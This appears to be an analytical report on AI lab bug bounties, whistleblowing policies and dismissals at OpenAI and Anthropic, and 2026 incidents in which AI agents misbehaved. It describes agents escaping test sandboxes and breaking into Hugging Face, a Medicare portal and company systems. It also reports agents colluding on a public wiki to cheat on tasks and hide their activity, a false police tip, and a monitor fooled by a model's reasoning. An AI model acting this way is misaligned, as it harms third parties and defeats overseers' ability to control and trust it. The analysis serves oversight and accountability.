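The safety maximum comes from journalist Tom Quinn's report on the launch. The security figure dates from November 2026, but the maximum before bonuses is still $100,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI had raised that maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Ordinary researchers will probably benefit more from another change in November, which more than quadrupled,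 on average, the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical flaws.

OpenAI's biology bounties began as short competitions and became an ongoing program. *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) invited experts in July 2025 to test ChatGPT agent, which had already been released. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The next version, in April 2026, had five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but did not announce how many people had taken part, how many had succeeded or how much it had paid. The higher reward might mean that nobody had won the old one, or that OpenAI wanted to attract better testers.

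Anthropic also raised its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025. The May 2025 program lasted about a week. The current program tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers. Applicants need relevant experience.

Slightly more is known about the results of OpenAI's safety bounty. When the essay appeared, OpenAI had rewarded only six findings, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay says the program started in July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so it is unclear how long those six findings took. The essay's favoured explanation for the small number is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have judged reports harshly. To choose between these explanations,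 we would need to know how many reports OpenAI received and its reasons for rejecting reports.

### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Ordinary software usually behaves the same way under the same conditions, but an AI model can respond differently to the same text. To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time. The essay argues that this threshold is far too high, since even an attack that rarely works can do a lot of harm.

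The arithmetic supports this criticism. An attack that works 5% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents will hijack about 500 of them. OpenAI's detailed terms allow some less reliable attacks if their impact is high, but the researcher must show that the result was not a fluke.

A flaw doesn't need to occur half the time for a company to confirm it. If it occurs with probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is:

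**1 − (1 − s)ⁿ**

If a reported problem appears in 5% of attempts, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company could ask for a measured success rate and a minimum number of attempts, then base the payment on the rate and the possible harm. This would still filter out flukes, but it would take more computing time.

### Confidentiality and researchers who publish

Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programs must sign confidentiality agreements. The agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. A participant who published confidential material would break the agreement and could lose the reward, be excluded from the program or be sued.

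Companies have a good reason to keep the prompts secret, because a working jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But the number of participants and successes and the total paid would be of little use to an attacker. If a company keeps these secret too, the public can't tell whether it left a model on sale after testers had defeated its safeguards. The SEC's rule against agreements that silence people would rarely help, because a dangerous answer from a model usually doesn't violate securities law.

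People who haven't signed an agreement with the company can publish a jailbreak on social media. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many do, sometimes irresponsibly. They give up any reward and probably safe harbour protection, which normally depends on following the company's disclosure rules. The company can't dismiss them as it could an employee, but it can close their accounts, a serious penalty for someone who studies its models for a living.

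Some findings are legally risky to report. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime regardless of intent, so a researcher whose test produces one can't safely save it as evidence. A company's safe harbour can't remove that risk. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on such material in only one of the 12 reporting systems they examined.

### Proposals for reporting a wider range of flaws

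Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, run by AI developers, security agencies and public incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the systems let people report anonymously, and nine allowed public disclosure. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a given flaw.

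A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the person who finds it has to report it to each company separately. The forms collect different information and range from 7 to 53 fields. Many also omit details that a developer needs to investigate. For example, they may collect the model's name but not its version or how the person was using it.

The proposed solution, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields. It covers any behaviour that violates a stated or implied safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm. Early questions sort the report by kind of flaw, and the reporter then gives only the details relevant to that kind. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it to several developers and databases at once.

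A shared form should bring in more true reports, but curl's experience suggests it could bring in more false ones too. A false report sent to five developers may take up five teams' time. The developers could reduce this duplicated work by sharing their assessments, though competitors may be reluctant to. The form also doesn't oblige any company to pay the reporter or fix the flaw.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends advertising bounties inside chatbots, paying more for the worst dangers, and publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons. Publishing examples would take little effort and make it much harder for a company to reject good reports unnoticed. The essay also suggests that models could grade submissions. This would save time, but a fabricated report might fool a model, as one fooled engineers at Sophos, so replaying the attack would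 be a better test.

The essay also recommends that companies study whether their bounties make any difference. Companies could count how many rewarded flaws their own testers had missed and measure how quickly the rewarded flaws were fixed. Those figures would be more informative than a maximum payment that hardly anyone receives.

### What outsiders cannot test

Even a generous and well-run bounty can reveal only what someone outside the company can observe. In the example of the withheld test result from section one, an outsider might discover that the model helps people make biological weapons, but could not show that the company knew this before the release, because the evidence would be in its internal files.

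The skipped cyberattack test would be equally hard to expose. Outsiders could run a similar test on the released model and might find a dangerous ability, but that would not prove that the company had never run the test. If the model passed, nobody outside would learn that the company had taken the risk. Google pays for attacks that steal model weights, but a researcher who fails to steal them still can't see how many employees have permission to download them.

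Another problem is that a public bounty usually begins once the model is available, so people who want to misuse it can start at the same time as the testers. A company could invite researchers to test a model before release, but it would decide who took part and whether to delay the release if they found a flaw. Researchers who were not invited could not test the model, even if the company was already using it internally.

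The essay briefly mentions a different kind of bounty, in which an outside organisation would pay a large sum to anyone who exposed dangerous practices inside an AI company. This would be an external reward program under the definitions in section one. Employees would be best placed to claim the money, but they would risk their jobs, which bug bounty researchers usually don't. Their evidence would often be a document or a conversation that nobody could check by running the model again.

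## Internal reporting and dismissals at OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee whose evidence is an internal document or a conversation can't use a bug bounty, so the obvious first step is the company's internal hotline. OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and has since published two versions of the rules for using it. Anthropic has published part of its rules. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that advises people working at AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish these policies.

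### What staff can report, and to whom

OpenAI published its first internal reporting policy in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The company promised to investigate misconduct, including violations of its own AI safety policies, but it referred concerns about business decisions, such as product launches, to the team responsible for the subject. An engineer's complaint that a launch was reckless could therefore go to the people planning the launch.

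In January, OpenAI (2026) replaced this three-page document with a 13-page one that gives AI safety concerns their own category. Staff can now report any good-faith concern that an OpenAI product could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing, risks from new abilities, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework. The withheld test result and the skipped cyberattack test from section one would both qualify, even if no one had broken a law.

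Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published.

| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
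| What staff can report | Misconduct and concerns about business decisions | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Who receives reports | Managers, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | The same, plus the Compliance team, which runs the Integrity Line | The responsible scaling officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
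| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who looks into them | Investigators for misconduct, the responsible team for business decisions | Investigators for misconduct, Compliance and technical experts for safety concerns | Apparently the responsible scaling officer |
| Whether the board sees them | Its audit committee sees some misconduct reports | Its audit or safety committee may see serious ones | Unclear |
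| Contractors | Covered | Covered, but they take some concerns to their own employer first | Unclear, though some research partners seem to qualify |

OpenAI now accepts a wide range of safety concerns, but it promises less to people who report them than to people who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. Between 30 and 45 days after closing a retaliation case, OpenAI may also ask the person who complained whether they have suffered any more retaliation. AIWI welcomes these deadlines, but OpenAI sets them only for misconduct.

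When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making, or made, the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation.

Suppose an engineer reports a test showing that a model OpenAI is about to release gives dangerous help with biological weapons. If the executives in charge haven't seen the result, the review should bring it to their attention. If they have already discussed it and decided to go ahead, Compliance can conclude that the right people made the decision and close the matter. The process is therefore much better suited to problems that leaders don't know about than to bad decisions they have already made.

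How OpenAI would handle the skipped test depends on whether the breach was intentional, which the person reporting it often won't know. An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct and calls for an investigation, while an accidental one would probably get only the safety review.

The 2024 policy also banned staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 version omits this ban and instead says that OpenAI cannot access Integrity Line data that would identify the sender. That is a stronger safeguard against tracing the message, but a manager could still guess the sender from the contents, so OpenAI should have kept the ban.

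When AIWI wrote its assessment, the officer who received RSP reports at Anthropic was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Kaplan could judge a technical claim far better than most compliance officers. But the officer is also responsible for implementing the RSP, so a report that Anthropic has broken it is likely to reflect on the officer's own work. Sending reports about the officer to the president only partly solves this, because the president also helps run the company.

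Employees can't use Anthropic's RSP channel to report a danger that the RSP doesn't address, and Anthropic changes what they can report through it whenever it rewrites the RSP. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

Much less is known about the other companies. xAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy is also mainly for its own workforce. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer questions for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its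 campaign, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company. California law now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel, so the question is mostly how well their channels work.

When a company keeps its reporting policy private, it is hard to interpret staff leaks to the press. In July 2025, xAI insiders leaked documents to Business Insider about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train the company's AI model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The insiders may have tried the internal channel without success or never have heard of it.

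### How well the policies protect people

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside legal and academic experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. By its count, the 2026 version wholly or partly adopts eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before receiving the review, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

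The most important change was probably giving the Compliance team a central role. Under the 2024 policy, concerns often went to the legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI if the reporter sued. Transformer called this a major conflict of interest. AIWI still finds it unclear how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives. If staff disagree with the outcome, the current policy gives them no way to appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee.

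It is also doubtful whether an employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that such contracts usually let managers do this despite an internal policy. A statute might still protect the employee even if OpenAI's promise does not.

AIWI advises people to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. This is sensible, but one figure it cites in support is misleading. It reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. If nearly everyone reports internally first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve such people, even if internal reporting is no riskier than going outside. Employers also can't easily punish someone for an anonymous SEC tip they don't know about. To compare the risks, we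 would need to know how many people used each route and how many of them faced retaliation.

### What the labs disclose about results

OpenAI and Anthropic do not regularly publish how many reports they receive, how many they substantiate or what happens to the people who report. Transformer notes that OpenAI had not committed to doing so. Anthropic goes slightly further by promising to monitor compliance with its policy and to arrange internal and external reviews. But AIWI could not find out what Anthropic measures, and Anthropic has not promised to publish the results.

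The only available figure on the use of internal reporting comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was reviewing Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the argument or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

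This is only slightly reassuring. At the median rate in the NAVEX data, 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a company with 2,000 staff would receive about 33 reports a year. If 0.69% of those concerned product quality and safety, as in the NAVEX data, it would receive one such report about every four years. AI researchers may well raise safety concerns more often than other employees do, but a count of zero on a single safety topic would still be expected whether the channel worked well or nobody trusted it.

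METR's review also shows that a problem can come to light without a hotline. METR had asked whether training might have affected the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which Anthropic relies on to spot bad behaviour. Anthropic first indicated that the effect was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the effect might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside expert who knew what to ask uncovered the mistake, even though there may have been no breach of the RSP for an employee to report and perhaps nobody had noticed the mistake before.

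METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

No representative survey of staff at frontier labs seems to exist. AIWI claims on its campaign page to have evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust their whistleblowing policies". That is plausible, but people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so we can't estimate from their views what percentage of staff trust these channels. A lab could easily find out by anonymously asking staff whether they know how to report a safety concern, whether they have ever kept one to themselves, and why.

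### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

OpenAI published its policy after a public dispute over what departing employees had to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left the company in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

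In the inequality from section one, p·A was zero for Kokotajlo, because outside reward programs offered him nothing for a warning about risks that broke no law. If he had been certain to lose $2 million, he would have spoken out only if doing so was worth more than $2 million to him. Even with a 50% chance that OpenAI would back down, it would have had to be worth more than $1 million. Few people value the freedom to criticise a former employer that highly.

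The agreements don't count as retaliation under the definition used here, because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign them whether or not they had reported anything. A count of retaliation cases would therefore omit them. They could still have silenced far more people than dismissals would, since they also applied to staff who had never thought of themselves as whistleblowers.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprinted the letter, which asked AI companies for four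 things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture in which staff can criticise openly
- no retaliation against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other routes have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the hotline belonged to OpenAI, and the letter's signatories also wanted someone outside the company to receive reports. The 2026 policy still doesn't offer this. Staff can report anonymously and go to a government body without telling OpenAI, but the board hears of a safety concern only if Compliance or a senior leader passes it on, and the policy doesn't mention independent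 expert organisations.

The fourth request was the most ambitious. An employee who publishes confidential details of a dangerous model might help attackers or competitors, and the company could not undo the damage if the concern proved mistaken. But without a last resort, a company could ignore every internal report about a danger that broke no law, knowing that staff could not report it elsewhere.

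In July 2024, lawyers announced a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Luskin's (2024) press release called the agreements illegal and asked the agency to defend employees' right to report to federal authorities. Transformer reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, though OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. The KBR case in section three showed that good intentions would not necessarily be a defence.

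Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the gap between his public comments and reports of the company's conduct. They asked for details of its whistleblower protections so they could judge whether the federal government needed to step in.

In the policy it published that October, OpenAI confirmed that staff could report to any agency that enforces the law. The pressure that produced results came from the press, former staff, lawyers and politicians rather than from the internal hotline. Speaking up is still a financial risk, though. OpenAI staff who lose their jobs can miss out on large future payouts even if their vested equity is safe, so the threat of dismissal remains powerful.

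### The executive who opposed a product launch

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as an example of AI companies silencing insiders, but they acknowledge that hardly anyone could prove the dismissal was retaliation. They are not neutral, since one of them, Koch, runs AIWI.

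The timing suggests retaliation, but less strongly than it seems to. If 200 employees object to a launch over the course of a year, and the company dismisses 3% of its staff annually for unrelated reasons, about six of the objectors will lose their jobs that year without any retaliation. About one of those dismissals will come within eight weeks of the objection, and newspapers will naturally report that one.

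The accusation against her doesn't clear the company either. An employer that wanted to punish an objector would look for a seemingly unrelated reason, and could investigate a complaint against a critic more harshly than the same complaint against someone else. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see the evidence of discrimination, know who complained and when, and know how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations, but none of this is public.

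Her objections, as described, would count as safety concerns under the policy OpenAI introduced the same month. But the policy can't resolve a dispute like this one, because OpenAI would be investigating its own alleged retaliation.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Early reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

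Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The table shows why each of the three says OpenAI dismissed them. It combines Forlini's report with *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors.

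| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Hugging Face investigation and contact with METR | How Korbak communicated with METR |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation and an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning understandable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email |

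On these accounts, the early description fits Korbak and Balesni but not Wang. She said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that IT had not removed it when she asked. According to Koch and his co-authors, she opened an email by accident and reported this within minutes. If that is true, dismissal seems harsh, but OpenAI has referred to a pattern of violations by the three and may know of other violations.

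On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *The Information*, a technology news site, had published an article about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model, and the three denied leaking concerns on the subject to the site. They also denied doing anything improper in their dealings with METR, and wrote that they believed all their contact with outside groups was part of their jobs. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

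OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but did not say what the violations were (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's account, but its silence doesn't mean that it had no good reason for the dismissals. Employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals in public, partly because anything they say could come up in a lawsuit.

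The most important missing fact is what information the researchers shared, if any. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help someone attack the company, although METR might also have needed some of them to understand how the agents escaped. OpenAI had not named the organisation involved. It is also unclear what the company had authorised Korbak and Balesni to discuss, or whether any of the three had used the Integrity Line.

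Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties is misconduct. Staff may report to outside authorities, but OpenAI's examples are all public bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress. Talking to METR could therefore be part of an employee's job or grounds for dismissal, depending on what OpenAI had authorised. If the authorisation was vague, OpenAI could decide afterwards that the employee had exceeded it.

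### Whether the law should protect sharing with safety groups

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand answers. In a post quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock of LawAI expressed no firm opinion on the dismissals because the facts were unknown, but explained that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, not those who go to the press or private groups. Bullock knew of no law that protected sharing information with an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this did not necessarily make the dismissals right.

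The post doesn't explain why the law shouldn't protect such sharing, but there is a good argument against protecting it. Anyone can set up a safety organisation. If the law protected disclosures to all such organisations, an engineer could send a description of how OpenAI guards its model weights to one with terrible security, and the company could do nothing. Unlike a regulator, a private group may have no legal duty to keep information confidential.

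The argument is much less convincing for an evaluator that the company has invited. METR can't do its job unless staff answer its questions frankly, and the company has already decided to trust it with confidential information. An employee who fears dismissal for saying too much will say as little as possible. A narrow protection could cover honest answers to an appointed evaluator about the subject of the evaluation, without allowing staff to send secrets to anyone they like.

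Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. They point out that less than three weeks earlier, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The criticism is fair if the researchers gave METR information that it needed for its investigation, but not if they gave confidential material to an organisation that had no agreement with OpenAI. When the article appeared on 12 October, OpenAI had not published any evidence that would settle the matter.

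The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever the reason for them. The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had made current employees afraid to speak up, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear is easy to understand. Staff can see that two colleagues who talked to outside evaluators as part of their work lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the only way they can see to protect themselves is to talk to evaluators less.

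### Why these cases cannot give a retaliation rate

A retaliation rate is the number of people punished for reporting divided by the number who reported, and neither number is known for OpenAI. The company dismissed at least four safety staff in disputed circumstances in 2026. It denies that any of the dismissals was retaliation, and Korbak and Balesni describe their contact with outside groups as ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. On these cases alone, the number of people punished for reporting could be anything from zero to four.

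The second number is even harder to determine, because OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in everyday discussions and to use the Integrity Line only when that isn't enough. OpenAI doesn't publish totals for either kind of report, so the totals used here are invented. If staff made 20 formal reports in a year, four cases of retaliation would be a rate of 20%. Counting everyone who objected to something in a meeting might raise the total to 400, which would lower the rate to 1%.

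The known cases also involve only people who were willing to talk or whose dismissal interested a newspaper. Someone who accepted a settlement and promised to keep quiet would not appear. All four known dismissals were at OpenAI, but that doesn't show that Anthropic treats people better, because OpenAI may attract more attention from journalists.

The labs could calculate a much better figure from their own records. For example, they could compare the share of employees who left within a year of reporting a concern under their own name with the share of similar colleagues who left over the same period without having reported anything. An outside auditor could check the calculation without publishing anyone's name.

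## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the problems found through their internal hotlines, but a series of accidents in 2026 provides a small direct test of which channels expose problems at frontier labs. In these accidents, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser) entered or misused real outside systems. In most of the cases that became public, we can tell who found the problem first.

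### The incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, and it announced this the next day.

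Starting in May, OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki for programmers as a message board, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that in late August two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits there. The researchers, one of whom runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had been searching the internet for this sort of activity.

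In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that the tests were simulations with no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of the break-ins. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and a third broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. In the fourth case, from January, an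 early version of another model broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious actions on real websites. One was a false tip about a murder that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

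Meta said in August that one of its models had broken into a real system during pre-release testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests.

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Public knew | Who surfaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | The victim |
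| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Weeks before September, possibly June | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Company's own review |
| Anthropic, company with the same name | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Company's own review |
| Anthropic, software package | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Company's own review |
| Anthropic, company's application | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Company's own review |
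| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September | Company's own review |
| Anthropic, UK government test | Unclear | By 4 August | 4 August | Government tester |
| Anthropic, actions on websites | July and other dates | Unclear | 9 October | Apparently the company's own review |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | August | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |

The table omits some cases because too few details are public. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found more websites with signs of unauthorised activity by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. Koch and his co-authors also mention incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, a much wider category than break-ins.

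### Counting by channel

The companies found six of the 11 incidents in their own reviews. A victim, outside researchers and a government tester each found one, and it is unclear how the Meta and Google incidents came to light. No incident is known to have come to light through an employee's report or a bug bounty.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one incident. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). If the table gave each organisation its own row, company reviews would account for the great majority of rows. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, so the number could grow.

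However, the reviews depended partly on the other channels. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while checking old records after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and found its fourth incident while preparing test records for an outside investigation of the first three. At least five of the six discoveries therefore followed from the breach that Hugging Face reported. Without that report, the companies might have found these cases much later or not at all.

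Victims can't be relied on to notice, though. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the break-in. Hugging Face, a technology company, could recognise an attack by an AI agent, but many smaller organisations could not.

Company reviews also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three of the four break-ins now known. Anthropic later reported that a second search, covering about 481 million records, found all four and nothing else as serious. In that search, however, Anthropic used Claude to review the records that an initial scan had flagged. In separate tests, an automated monitor would have missed the software-package incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

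### Why employees' reports may not appear

The absence of employee reports does not show that internal hotlines failed. Like the SEC's figures on award winners, the count leaves out problems that a company fixed after an internal report. An employee's warning may also have started a search that the company later described as its own review.

Suppose employees report 20 faulty test set-ups in a year, and managers fix 18 of them before an agent does harm. The other two lead to break-ins, which the company discloses after an investigation. A table like the one above would show two discoveries by the company and none by employees, although employees had found all 20 problems.

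Insiders did help the public learn about the German wiki. The outside researchers found the edits, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people also said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. If the four are right, some of the people best placed to find other incidents could not persuade the company to look for them, and a hotline run by the company might not have helped.

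The lack of bug bounty discoveries is even less surprising, since most of these incidents happened during training or testing, where outside researchers couldn't see them. The German wiki was an exception because the agents left messages on a public site, where anyone who knew what to look for could find them.

Nobody has counted the false alarms in this search for rogue agents. The wiki finding was largely correct. OpenAI acknowledged the incident but disagreed with an outside expert who called some of the agents' activity on the wiki a hacking attempt. Researchers can also blame the wrong company, because an agent can easily give itself a misleading name.

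### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach. On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and gaining unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using an internal system to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

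The system became unavailable on 4 July, and an investigation the next day found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut it down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

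This resembles the hospital studies, in which administrators thought staff often failed to recognise harm as something to report. The on-call staff had the information but judged that the test could continue, so neither anonymity nor a large award would necessarily have changed what they did. A rule requiring them to report any unexpected internet access to a named senior person might have changed it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

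Koch and his co-authors criticise OpenAI for disclosing its part in the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. That is a little unfair if OpenAI's timeline is accurate, because the company identified the link on 20 July and went public a day later. The missed warnings in May and June are a more serious failing.

### How long disclosure took

For the cases with usable dates, the table splits the time before the public learned of the incident into two parts. Where a company gave a date only by month, the table shows a range.

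| Incident | From the event to the company knowing | From the company knowing to the public knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 43 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | 6 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days |

Detection took longer than disclosure in three of these four cases, and possibly in all four. A reward for employees can speed up disclosure only once somebody knows there is a problem. The January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months, and for most of that time perhaps nobody could have reported it.

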